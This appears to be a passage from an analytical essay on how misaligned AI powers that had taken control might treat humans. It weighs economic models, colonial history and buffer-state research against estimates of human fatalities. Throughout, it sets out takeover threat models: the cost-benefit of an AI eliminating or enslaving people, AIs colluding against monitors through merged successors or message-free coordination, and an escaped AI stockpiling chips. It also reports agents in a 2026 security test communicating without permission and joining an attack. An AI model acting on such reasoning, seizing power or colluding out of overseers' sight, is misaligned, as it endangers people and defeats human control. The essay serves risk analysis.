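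In his model, however, workers as a group earn more than they did before the new AI arrived, so he does not predict starvation wages. A few workers sent to a zone without AI, where they worked as people used to, would produce as much as before. If the economy is efficient, they must contribute at least that much in the economy with AI, and their pay matches what they contribute.

This argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, its workers must outbid AIs for it. Restrepo replies that income from labour and land together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. This reply holds only if the AI powers respect their ownership.

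Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more worried about scarce land. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c.

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6 for L, 0.3 for K and 0.1 for W, and AI multiplies both L and K by 1,000 while A and W stay the same. Wages then fall by half.

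Better technology could make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may for many years. But he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits, while land stays scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would die and the survivors' labor would become more valuable. AIs that can do every job remove this floor, since they can keep working for a wage that would not feed a human. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

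He was writing about wages, and people could still live well on dividends or welfare payments. They would then be like Hanson's retirees, a class that owned property but could not defend it by force, and their safety would depend on rules.

Comparative advantage also leaves out theft. It shows that two parties who each keep what they own do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but a power strong enough to take the other's land could do that instead. In the comments on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, one participant argued that a superintelligence able to force humans to work would not need to trade with them, though it might not care enough about their output to bother forcing them. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people now keep far fewer of them, largely for entertainment.

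### Colonies that wanted labour and colonies that wanted land

European colonists treated conquered peoples differently depending on what they wanted from them. Spain forced Andean villages to send workers to the silver mines at Potosí, so it needed those villages to survive. British settlers in Australia wanted pasture for sheep, and the people already living on that land were in their way.

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe argues that settlers who come to stay, as in Australia, try to dissolve the native society and build a new one on the land they have taken. He distinguishes this from genocide, although it has often led to genocide. Settlers can also break up a society by moving its people elsewhere or forcing them to assimilate. An AI power that wanted land and energy but had no use for human workers would have similar reasons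 to remove people, and might do it without killing them all.

The difference even affected how colonists regarded births. In the American colonies the child of an enslaved woman was normally a slave, so each birth added to her owner's property. A birth in a native nation, by contrast, added another person with a claim to land that settlers wanted.

Being useful can keep a people alive but enslaved. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers have little reason to keep slaves, because captives produce too little beyond their own food to make up for the work of guarding them. Suppose a captive produces 10 units, eats 4, and guarding him uses up 7. The captor loses 1 unit. If automated surveillance reduces the guarding to 1 unit, the captor gains 5. An AI could make forced labour profitable in places where human masters would have found guarding too much work.

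Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people and argues that the AI's self-interest would protect them from pointless cruelty. A patient owner would feed and educate its slaves and treat their illnesses wherever that raised their output over time. But the same owner would have a reason to be cruel when that raised output, and no reason to feed people too old or sick to work. It also wouldn't look after healthy workers if it could replace them cheaply. Caribbean sugar planters often worked enslaved people to death while new captives were cheap to buy.

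### States that need their citizens

Usefulness has sometimes brought people rights as well as survival. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on their labor, taxes and military service. A state that needed educated workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police force, and they may refuse his orders.

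AI could weaken each of these ties without any AI seizing power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or skilled. One that relies on automated police has less reason to fear that its police will side with protesters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar income. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and depend less on everyone else.

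Paying every citizen an income from AI profits would help people who lost their wages, but it would not make the government depend on its citizens for money again. Citizens would instead depend on the government, and could lose the income if they displeased it.

The rentier comparison suggests a risk rather than a certain outcome. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, so its institutions did not have to develop under a government that did not need taxpayers.

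The historical argument also has a gap, because serf-owners and slave-owners needed labour too and gave few rights in return. One difference may be whether a ruler can force people to do the work. A guard can make someone dig a ditch, but it is much harder to force someone to invent a machine or fight bravely. People whose work is hard to force can bargain even when they can't leave. If AI takes over research and administration before digging and carrying, humans may remain useful for some time but lose most of the bargaining power that once came with being useful.

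### How much economies still depend on human labour

Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. In the economy Restrepo describes, this share would fall towards zero, so a long and steep decline would be one sign that AI was replacing people rather than helping them work.

Labour's share of national income is an imprecise guide. It can fall for reasons other than AI, or while wages rise, as in Restrepo's model. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, which might show that people are losing influence before their pay falls.

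AIs still depend on human workers to run power grids and chip plants. But whether a future AI power would rather tax humans or replace them depends on what it could earn from the same land and energy without human workers, so no measure of what people earn or decide today can settle the question.

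## The cost of elimination and the cost of keeping people alive

An AI power that could get more from the Earth without people would have a reason to remove them, but perhaps a very small one. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and our galaxy alone contains at least a hundred billion stars. An AI that expected to use most of that energy would gain almost nothing by removing people from one planet. It might also lose almost nothing, so a slight preference either way could decide whether it removed them.

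### What a power has to compare

Killing everyone would free resources worth R to a power, including any time the power would otherwise lose by keeping the Earth habitable. It would also remove the danger humans pose, and removing that danger is worth D. The cost of keeping people alive is the sum of R and D.

The cost of elimination consists of the effort of killing people and any damage they do while resisting (K), the loss of what they produce and run (L), punishment by other powers (P) and any value the power places on people being alive (W). Killing pays when

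R + D > K + L + P + W.

Humans cannot hurt a dominant AI, and it doesn't need them, so D, K and L are close to zero. If no other power objects, P is also zero, and the comparison reduces to R > W. Both can be measured as shares of everything the AI will ever control. If R is one billionth, people live if W is two billionths and die if it is half a billionth. A preference too weak to affect anything else the AI does would therefore decide whether people live.

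### How little there is to gain

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

An AI that didn't keep people alive would mainly save time. If it built factories and power stations as fast as it could, it would wreck the human habitat and kill a great many people. Christiano thinks that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Many stars will burn for more than ten billion years, and a month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

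Comparing energy gives similar figures. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. Letting the Earth keep all the sunlight it now receives would take about one part in two billion of that output.

The calculation is different for an AI that has not yet left the Earth. Farms cover more than a third of the land, so people occupy a large share of what the AI could use today, though a tiny share of what it may have later. R is therefore small only for an AI that is willing to wait. If an AI values each month 1 per cent less than the month before, it loses 1 per cent of everything it hopes for by waiting a month, and 1 per cent is ten million times as large as a billionth. A more patient AI loses less by building around people, so patience makes keeping them more attractive here, whereas in the previous section it made replacing them more attractive.

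Christiano still thought a takeover about as likely as not to kill billions of people. He thought the most likely reason was war between AIs, in which a few days' delay could matter a lot. A weak AI might also kill many people while taking over, to carry out threats or because it could not otherwise be sure that humans wouldn't interfere. An AI could also want something that conflicts with human survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or be in a hurry, or dislike people. He thought each of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about people at all.

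### An AI that does not care at all

Soares wrote about that last case. If W is zero, any gain is enough. Soares points out that plants and animals contain a lot of energy, and that an AI can burn them as well as collect sunlight. It could also kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze if it built collectors all the way round the Sun.

Soares also thinks people would remain dangerous, because humans who have built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. He expects an AI to find it easier to eliminate humanity than to protect everything it owns from whatever people build next.

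Another participant in the discussion, apparently the researcher Carl Shulman, replied that guarding people would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and their energy use would not be large compared with that of the person's own body. The same police could run the place where people lived. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* mentions that the human brain runs on only 20 watts. A resting body uses about 100. Five guards as efficient as a brain would therefore need about as much energy as the person they watched. Guarding eight billion people this way would take 0.8 terawatts, or about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output.

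This is a good answer for an AI that already has reliable police everywhere. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the same point about an AI with a very strong advantage, arguing that the machinery needed to keep people safe and harmless would take only a fraction of the resources set aside for them. But an AI that has only just escaped from its developers' computers has no police to spare.

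### Whether an AI would care a little

Soares observes that people who no longer need horses still keep some because they enjoy having them. He agrees that an AI that felt that way about humans would spare them, but he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it, even if nobody made that happen on purpose, because preferences seem to form in a messy way. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total, and people would pay much more than that to protect the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might pick up such concern from human writing, and compares it to what people would feel about a civilisation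 of intelligent octopuses, which few would want to let die out if they could save it without giving anything up.

This kind of concern may not be for people as they are. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but it might replace people with a version it preferred, which he counts as killing them. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would mean changing the animals a good deal. In a related exchange, Christiano answered that someone who tries to help another creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else. He was describing ordinary human kindness, and much of his disagreement with Soares is about whether an AI's concern would work the same way.

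An AI that felt nothing for people might also spare them because someone else wanted it to. It might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or at least for stored scans of human brains. Some writers add that the AI could in effect bargain with agents it will never meet, if each side predicted what the other would do. Soares allows that an AI might sell scans to aliens, but he doesn't think most people would call that survival.

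### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50 per cent of the people now alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes. He also guessed that the chance of human extinction in that case would be 25 per cent.

The largest part of the risk comes from industrial expansion. Machines give off heat, and enough of them could boil the oceans. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive through this. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20 per cent, because the AIs might be impatient, be racing one another or never get round to it. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore roughly 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8). He then allows for AIs that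 care more than slightly and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself could also be deadly. In the cases where expansion does not wipe people out, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power, including failed attempts by other AIs, to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. AIs might also want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounted to death, perhaps because training had left them with odd preferences about humans. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of killing many people and a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone.

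Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. He thinks that keeping people alive without preserving the Earth would take less, and that keeping them only as computer emulations of their brains might take about a trillionth. AIs that cared very little could destroy the oceans and forests and keep humanity in a shelter, just as a protected reserve may be far smaller than the land its inhabitants started with.

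One reader of Greenblatt's notes followed the argument but could not put the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans above 10 to 15 per cent. He gave only about 1 per cent to concern that came from training, because he expected most such concern to go wrong. The AI might, for instance, fill its computers with crude simulated humans who praised it all day. Most of the case for survival depends on the estimate of slight caring, since replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 12 lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to about 10.

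A second objection is that a billionth of the universe is still a great deal. Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and must give up one of them to preserve the Earth. If it values each galaxy equally, however many it has, it will spare the Earth only if it values the Earth more than a whole galaxy. An AI that thinks in proportions would see the loss as one part in a billion, and a very slight concern for humanity would outweigh it. Greenblatt replied that he meant this proportional kind of caring and that people often show it. Even among people who try to do as much good as possible, most would refuse to kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy.

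Another critic doubts that an AI would kill about half of humanity. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. Across all futures, including those without a takeover, this critic gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between.

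From these figures the critic concludes that a takeover would kill 89 per cent of people in expectation. The critic seems to count as takeovers only the cases in which more than 1 per cent of people die. If AIs also took power almost bloodlessly in a third of the other cases, the figure would fall to about 57 per cent, not far from Greenblatt's. The two may disagree less about how many people would die than about whether any outcome would fall between a few deaths and extinction.

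All of these numbers are judgements about minds that nobody has built, and no data support them. Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort" and thinks moderate disagreement about the figures should not change what anyone does, since people would lose control of their future either way. Shulman gives the question more weight because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up owning the galaxies.

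### What AIs still need people for

Everything so far has assumed that an AI could run its own affairs after people are gone, but at present it could not. In response to the suggestion that a superintelligence might cause everyone on Earth to drop dead in the same second, the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that did this in a world like today's would probably doom itself.

People run the power stations and make the spare parts that keep them working. The processors that AIs run on last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies around the world at each step. Much of the knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

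An AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but it could not be certain without trying. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the skilled workers to cooperate while it learned, but there are many of them, in many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not mind dying with everyone else, but it would also have less reason to seize resources.

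A commenter complained that this argument never considers how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious ways around parts of it. For example, an AI could stockpile processors, run only its most important copies and power them with solar panels and batteries. If it needed only a tenth of the world's processors, it could keep the rest as spares and might last well beyond seven years. That would give it time to learn skills it lacked, but with no people left to help, it would permanently lose any it could not recover on its own.

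An AI's dependence on human workers also wouldn't protect everyone. Suppose that 100 million people could run the power grids and chip plants, and the farms and towns that support the workers. The AI would need those people, but it would have no practical reason to keep the other 99 per cent of humanity alive. The workers would be a subject labour force, and the AI would need them only until machines could do their jobs.

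How soon that might happen depends largely on robots. In late 2026 robots weld car bodies, carry goods around warehouses and move silicon wafers between machines in chip plants. People designed these buildings around the robots, and the tasks hardly vary. Repair work is much less predictable. A crew restoring a power line after a storm has to reach the fault, find out what broke and improvise. An engineer working out why a chip plant has started producing more faulty chips may rely on years of experience with one kind of machine. Grids and advanced chip plants still need people for this kind of work.

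An AI in control of today's robots could therefore take over much of the carrying, inspecting and routine operation, but not the whole chain. Better mechanical hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. But once one robot has learned to rebuild a transformer, its owner can copy the skill to every robot of the same type. So an AI could depend on human repair crews for a long time and then quickly stop needing them.

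### Weak and dominant powers

The drawbacks and benefits of killing people do not all change together as an AI grows stronger. At first, it depends on an electricity grid that people run. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of eventually gaining control, but would have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping itself running if it killed everyone now. It will then leave people alone, however little it cares about them.

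Some years later, the AI has robots that can maintain its power stations and make its chips. Humans still have missiles and could still build a rival AI. Suppose the AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it spares them and a 90 per cent chance if it kills most of them first. Killing them is now worth a tenth of everything it would gain by winning. That is a hundred million times the billionth at the top of Christiano's range, so a slight concern for people would not come close to stopping it.

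If a powerful AI defeats humanity, humans can no longer threaten it. It could kill the survivors with very little effort, but it would gain only their share of resources, perhaps a billionth of the total. Even slight concern for them might be enough for it to let them live.

On these figures, people are in most danger from an AI that no longer needs them but still fears them. Greenblatt doubts that mass killing would help even then, because it could provoke a much stronger response, and an AI that slowly gathered power might never need to take that risk. He also pointed out that people who seize power in a coup often try to avoid bloodshed. Critics answered that coup leaders want a population to govern and foreign buyers for their minerals, and that an AI might want neither. The objection to the coup comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that killing people would improve an AI's chances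 of winning.

With several AI powers, the danger could last much longer, because an AI that no longer feared humans might still need every advantage over its rivals.

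## Rivalry and agreement among the AI powers

Two rival AI powers may want the same workers, land or power stations. If people can choose between them, each power has a reason to treat people better than the other does. Otherwise, each has a reason to seize what it wants before the other does. The powers might also agree on who gets what, and that agreement could help or harm people.

### Moving to a rival

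In the competition model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, people can choose where to produce. Each AI is too strong for any government to punish. It can take what it likes from the people in its own area, but nothing from another AI. When an AI takes people's zinc, their only useful response is to move some of their production to a rival's area.

In each period the AI can take everything, or it can "skim", taking less and leaving people enough that they stay. If it ever takes everything, people leave for good, and from then on it gets only what it can take from whatever they left behind. It will hold back if it is patient enough, as will an AI that taxes people who cannot leave. Taking everything would reduce that AI's income because trapped people produce little once they have lost everything, whereas people who can leave go on producing for a rival and keep more of what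 they make.

People's threat to leave one AI for a rival is easier to believe than a threat to cut off a data centre. By the time they decide whether to leave, their current AI has already taken everything, so they gain by moving if the rival would take less in future.

How well this works depends on how much of their production people can move. Suppose, as in the taxation example, that taking everything brings the AI 100 in the first period, and that skimming brings it 30 in every period. Let δ be the value the AI puts on next period's income relative to the same income now. If people can move 95 per cent of their production, an AI that takes everything will get only 5 per period afterwards, so it skims if δ is again at least 0.74. If they can move 80 per cent, δ must be at least 0.875. If they can move only 60 per cent, an AI that takes everything will still get 40 per period afterwards,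 which is more than it would get by skimming, so it takes everything however patient it is.

People could easily move money, software and their own skills, but not farms, mines or power stations. They would also need to be able to leave, with or without permission. East Germany lost millions of people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. An AI that no government could punish could presumably guard a border too, but the AIs in Thompson's model can't.

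The model also needs a rival that takes less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing. The rival's terms limit what the local AI can take. If the rival takes 40 of every 100 units, and moving would leave people another 10 units worse off, the local AI can take almost 50 before they leave. If both AIs agree to take 80, people gain nothing by moving. Each AI would be tempted to take less than agreed to attract the other's workers, as members of a price-fixing cartel are tempted to undercut one another. Thompson accepts that people lose the exit option if AIs collude, people cannot move, or one AI is far stronger than the rest.

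The rival must also want the people who come to it. Refugees bring their labour but leave their land behind. If no AI needs human labour, the rival has no reason to let them in, and an AI that wants their land benefits when they leave.

### The Great Lakes peoples between two empires

In the first half of the eighteenth century, the peoples around the Great Lakes could choose between France and Britain. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White gave that name to the relationship that developed there. *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?* (Deloria, 2006) quotes his description of it as one in which whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

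France mainly wanted trade, while British colonists were spreading inland and taking land. According to the Newberry Library's *Native Nations in an Age of Empire and Revolution, 1750-1783*, France's native allies treated the French governor as a "father", whose duties were to settle quarrels, give presents and protect them. These allies often played the two empires off against each other.

The French alliance protected its members from some dangers but exposed them to others, because France expected help in its wars in return. Jennings (1992), in a review of *The Middle Ground*, points out that French officials made peace between allied nations partly so that those nations could fight France's enemies together. By the middle of the century, Wyandot chiefs were complaining about the endless wars France demanded of them.

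During the Seven Years' War, native warriors helped France destroy a British army under General Braddock. In 1758 the Lenape and several other nations made peace with Britain, which was a serious blow to the French. These nations could greatly help or harm either empire, but they had no seat at the Paris negotiations that ended the war in 1763. After France lost, Britain no longer had to compete with it for the nations' support. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, denied them most of their customary presents and preferred to intimidate them.

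Amherst underestimated the Native nations, and an alliance that the Ottawa leader Pontiac had helped form seized British forts across the region. In 1763 the king forbade most settlement west of the Appalachians, partly to calm the frontier. His officials enforced the ban badly, and the allied nations later suffered smallpox and several heavy defeats. But they had won a concession without a second empire to turn to, because they could still fight.

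The American Revolution again gave the Lenape two rival powers to deal with, but this did not make them safe. The Lenape signed a treaty with the Americans in 1778. Three years later, hundreds of American soldiers sacked two of their villages. The year after that, British troops imprisoned a group of Lenape they accused of helping the Americans.

The Newberry Library dates the end of the native nations' leverage to the aftermath of the Revolution. White continues the story to 1815, with good reason, since many of them fought beside the British in the War of 1812. At the peace talks in Ghent, British negotiators demanded a native buffer state between Canada and the United States, then dropped the demand. This left the nations south of the border with no second power to turn to.

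Deloria warns against applying White's idea widely, because a middle ground requires the two sides to be roughly equal in power. The warning applies strongly to AI. The Great Lakes peoples could defeat European armies, and both empires wanted their furs and warriors. Competition between the empires made what these peoples already had to offer more valuable. If humans could neither fight nor do useful work, a second AI power would have no reason to compete for their support.

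### Why buffer states die

The Lenape suffered because each side suspected them of helping the other. A state between two rivals is in similar danger, even if neither rival wants its territory very much.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that each rival fears the other will conquer the buffer state between them and gain strength and a strategic advantage. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can credibly promise to do so.

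An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to conquest. Suppose that when one rival takes the buffer state, it gains 10 but loses 12 in the fighting, and the other rival loses 10. The conqueror ends up 2 worse off, so it would not attack if it could trust the other rival not to. But if it waits and the other rival takes the buffer state, it loses 10. Attacking first becomes the better choice once it thinks the other rival has more than a 20 per cent chance of attacking. The other rival can make the same calculation, so each has reason to worry that the other will attack out of fear.

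Fazal tested the argument with event history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. It estimates a surviving state's chance of dying in a given year, and how that chance changes with features such as location, strength and alliances. A state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, so its people may well survive.

Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on Fazal's article, describes a sample of 202 states from 1816 onwards. Fifty of them died, 35 violently. A state counted as a buffer if it lay between two long-standing rivals, unless an ocean separated them. According to these second-hand figures, a buffer state was about 2.4 times as likely as an otherwise similar state to die violently in any given year, and about 3.1 times as likely to die by any means.

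A difference of that size adds up. If an ordinary state had a 0.3 per cent chance of a violent death each year, a buffer state would have about a 0.7 per cent chance. Over a century, the ordinary state's chance would be 26 per cent and the buffer state's about 51 per cent.

Fazal also found only a weak connection between a state's power and its survival, and alliances had no clear benefit, according to the study notes. Most of the evidence is from before 1945, because violent state death almost ceased after that.

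Buffer states might die for some other reason that also makes them buffers. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that states in territorial disputes were more likely to die. Such disputes could cause both the rivalry around a buffer state and its conquest. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests this explanation on a wider set of cases, including groups that control territory without recognition from other states. It finds strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous and none that territorial disputes explain the danger. Buffers were also more likely to lose their wars, which accounts for some of the extra deaths.

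The result is useful for thinking about AI, but people would probably not occupy a strip of land between two AIs, because rival AIs' data centres might stand in the same country or even on the same street. Human property, wherever it was, would act as a buffer if taking it gave one AI an advantage over another. There might also be less warning of an attack. The rivals Fazal studied had to march armies across borders, which their neighbours had some chance to notice, but an AI that could take over a power station through its control software might do so without any warning.

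### The partitions of Poland

Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Fazal uses it as a case, although Poland disappeared before her data begin. By 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Prussia and Austria feared Russia would become too strong. The three powers settled this by each taking a piece of Poland. Maria Theresa of Austria had moral doubts, but if she had refused her share, Austria would have fallen behind its neighbours and Poland would probably have lost the land anyway.

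The Poles then tried to make themselves safer by allying with Prussia in 1790 and adopting a constitution in 1791 that would have strengthened their government. Russia invaded the following year. Prussia abandoned its ally and joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. After a failed Polish uprising, the three powers divided the rest of the country in 1795.

Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide Poland rather than compete for all of it. They may have found this easier than agreeing to leave it alone, because preserving Poland would have required each to trust the other two year after year. Once they had divided it, each held its own share with its own troops. The division ended Poland's existence as a state, but it preserved a rough balance of power among the three in eastern Europe for a time.

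### Seizing resources in a war

War between AIs would give them a much stronger incentive to seize human property, because they might need the resources immediately. For this reason, Christiano thought war was the most likely way for a takeover to kill billions of people.

Suppose two evenly matched AIs are at war, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent by seizing the world's farms and power stations. If it cared only slightly about people, even that small advantage would far outweigh its concern for them, so it might not spare them during the war even if it would gladly have done so afterwards.

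If two AIs both seized whatever human property they could reach, they might end up evenly matched again, having ruined the people between them for no gain. If they cared even slightly about people, both would prefer a truce that covered that property. They would need a way to trust each other to keep it, and AIs that could trust each other might also find other things to agree on.

### How rival AIs might combine against people

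Some people hope to control misaligned AIs by setting them against one another. If the AIs want different things, one could watch another and earn a reward for reporting any plot. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail, because the AIs could offer one another far more than people would offer any of them.

Whether an AI reports a plot depends partly on the size of the reward for doing so. Suppose a plot by two AIs has a 10 per cent chance of success if both take part, and each would then get half of everything. If one AI thinks there is an even chance that the other will report it, joining the plot is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent of everything. It would not report the plot for less than that. People could promise more, since they own nearly everything now, but the AI would have to believe that they would still pay once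 the danger had passed. If the AIs trusted one another less, a smaller reward would be enough.

*A Common-Sense Case* gives several reasons to think the AIs would be able to rely on one another. One is that superintelligent AIs might learn to write down their goals exactly and read one another's code. They could then build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, and hand everything to it. If one AI wanted paperclips and another wanted staples, the successor would pursue both, so neither would have to trust the other afterwards. The weights might depend on how strong each AI had been.

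People could not join such an agreement if they were unable to write down their own goals or check the successor's. One of the AIs could teach them how, but it would gain nothing from having another party to share with. Human interests would then count only if one of the original AIs cared about people.

Building the successor would be a problem because each AI would be tempted to tamper with it. The essay suggests cryptography might let each of them approve the finished program only if it had the agreed goals. It adds that people make treaties despite similar temptations, so AIs should be able to as well.

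Another argument is that AIs might not need to communicate to plot together. If there is one best way to reason, very capable AIs will reason alike. Each could then predict what the others would do by asking what it would do in their place. If it decided to join a plot, it could infer that they had decided the same, so the plot could form without any messages for anyone to intercept. People couldn't take part because they would reason too differently.

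This argument works best for AIs in identical positions. An AI with twice as many data centres as its rival faces a different choice, even if both reason perfectly. It might expect to win alone, and the weaker AI would know that. The AIs would also have to know that they reasoned alike, and each could gain by convincing the other that they did when they didn't.

The essay's main argument does not depend on these special abilities. It describes two industrial nations that hate each other and both want the land of a small tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations' diplomats meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and each nation soon learns what the tribe has offered. The targeted nation can then make its rival a better offer, perhaps by conceding an unrelated trade dispute. The two nations agree and the tribe loses, though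 neither nation had to like the other more than it liked the tribe.

European governments made agreements of this kind, such as the rules for claiming African land that they set at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. But while frequent meetings help rivals find a bargain, they don't make a weak party's help worthless. French and British diplomats also talked constantly, yet each empire still needed warriors that the other could not supply, and the Great Lakes peoples did well between them for decades.

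A commenter on the essay made a more hopeful prediction. Some AIs might be partly aligned with human interests, and concern for people could be the obvious thing for them to unite around. The others might then have to form an opposing alliance. The commenter compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

The comparison is less reassuring for those the alliance is meant to protect. Britain went to war in 1939 because Germany had invaded Poland, but it later allied with the Soviet Union, which had also invaded Poland and controlled it when the war ended. An alliance of friendly AIs might likewise need a powerful partner that wanted something from people.

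### AIs with different owners

Many of these agreements depend on AIs being able to examine one another, and it isn't clear why AIs with competing owners could. A company can study its own AI with every tool it has, but it won't willingly show a competitor's AI the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. So while owners keep control, each will probably know more about its own AI than any rival AI does. An AI that wanted to plot with a competitor's system would have to trust a system it knew little about, and which the competitor was watching closely.

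Methods that help AIs trust one another might also help people oversee them. If one AI could tell from another's weights whether it would keep a promise, people could try the same method to check whether an AI was loyal. An AI that messaged others in search of allies also could not be sure who was answering, since a human investigator might pose as a fellow plotter. Making AIs trustworthy to people and making them trustworthy to one another are probably related problems, so it would be a little strange if the first were impossible and the second easy.

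An AI might understand what it finds in another AI's weights when people cannot. People could ask a third AI to explain, but they would then have to trust that AI.

AIs that had escaped their owners could choose to show one another their weights, but an AI that did so might also show a rival how to deceive or manipulate it. The rival would need to know that the program it had inspected was the one in use everywhere, with no hidden copies that had other instructions. Such copies would be harder for inspectors to find than missile silos, which are large and hard to move, because the weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives.

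AIs from the same developer have fewer of these difficulties, especially if they are copies of one model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a large number of OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission during a security test the month before, and that many of them had joined an attack on another company. All these agents came from one developer, so the incident is much weaker evidence about how rival companies' AIs would behave.

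Opaque AIs would find it hard both to form a secret alliance against people and to promise not to seize human property. Owners who keep their systems secret from one another may therefore reduce the danger of collusion but increase the danger of a race.

### Agreements to leave people alone

Rivals have sometimes agreed to preserve the country between them. By the 1890s Britain held Burma, west of Siam (now Thailand), and France held Indochina, to the east. In 1896 they agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. Siam stayed independent, although it gave up large outlying territories to both empires. Each empire could easily have seen the other's army on the march, so neither had to rely on the other's word alone.

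AIs that could verify one another's promises might also be able to verify promises about people. Satellites and shared sensors could show each AI whether the other was moving in on human land, which would reduce the fear that leads powers to destroy buffer states. But the same AIs could instead agree to divide the land between them.

Suppose that human land is worth 10 units of resources to two AIs, and that removing the people would use up 4. If the AIs take the land and share the gains equally, each gets 3, whereas neither gets anything if they leave it alone. Two AIs that don't care about people will divide the land, and reliable promises between them only make that easier.

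The result can change if one of the AIs cares whether the people survive. Suppose it values their survival at 7. If it joins in the division, it gains 3 and loses 7, which leaves it 4 worse off. It does better by giving the other AI 3.5 to stay away. The other AI gets 3.5 instead of 3, so it accepts, and the people survive. One sympathetic AI could protect people this way even if it was no stronger than its rival, as long as both could rely on the agreement.

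The payment could also encourage threats. An AI that had never wanted the land might prepare to take it only because it learned that someone would pay it to stop.

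## Recognition as a member

When two AIs agree to divide human land, or when one pays the other to leave it alone, the people living there are only what the AIs are bargaining over. They would be better off if the AIs recognised them as members with rights. Recognition can change what everyone else does when someone attacks a people, even though it doesn't make that people stronger.

### What recognition adds to strength

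In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on Cherokee land. The court refused to hear the case because it did not consider the nation a foreign state with the right to sue there. A year later the court did hear the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living on Cherokee land without a state licence, and it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. But in 1835 the US government signed a removal treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority from their own government, and three years later the army enforced it.

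The Cherokee could make treaties, but they could not choose who signed for them or take their own complaint to the court. No other power treated their removal by soldiers as a violation. Humanity would also have trouble controlling who signed for it, since no single body represents everyone. An AI that wanted land could deal with whichever government asked for the least.

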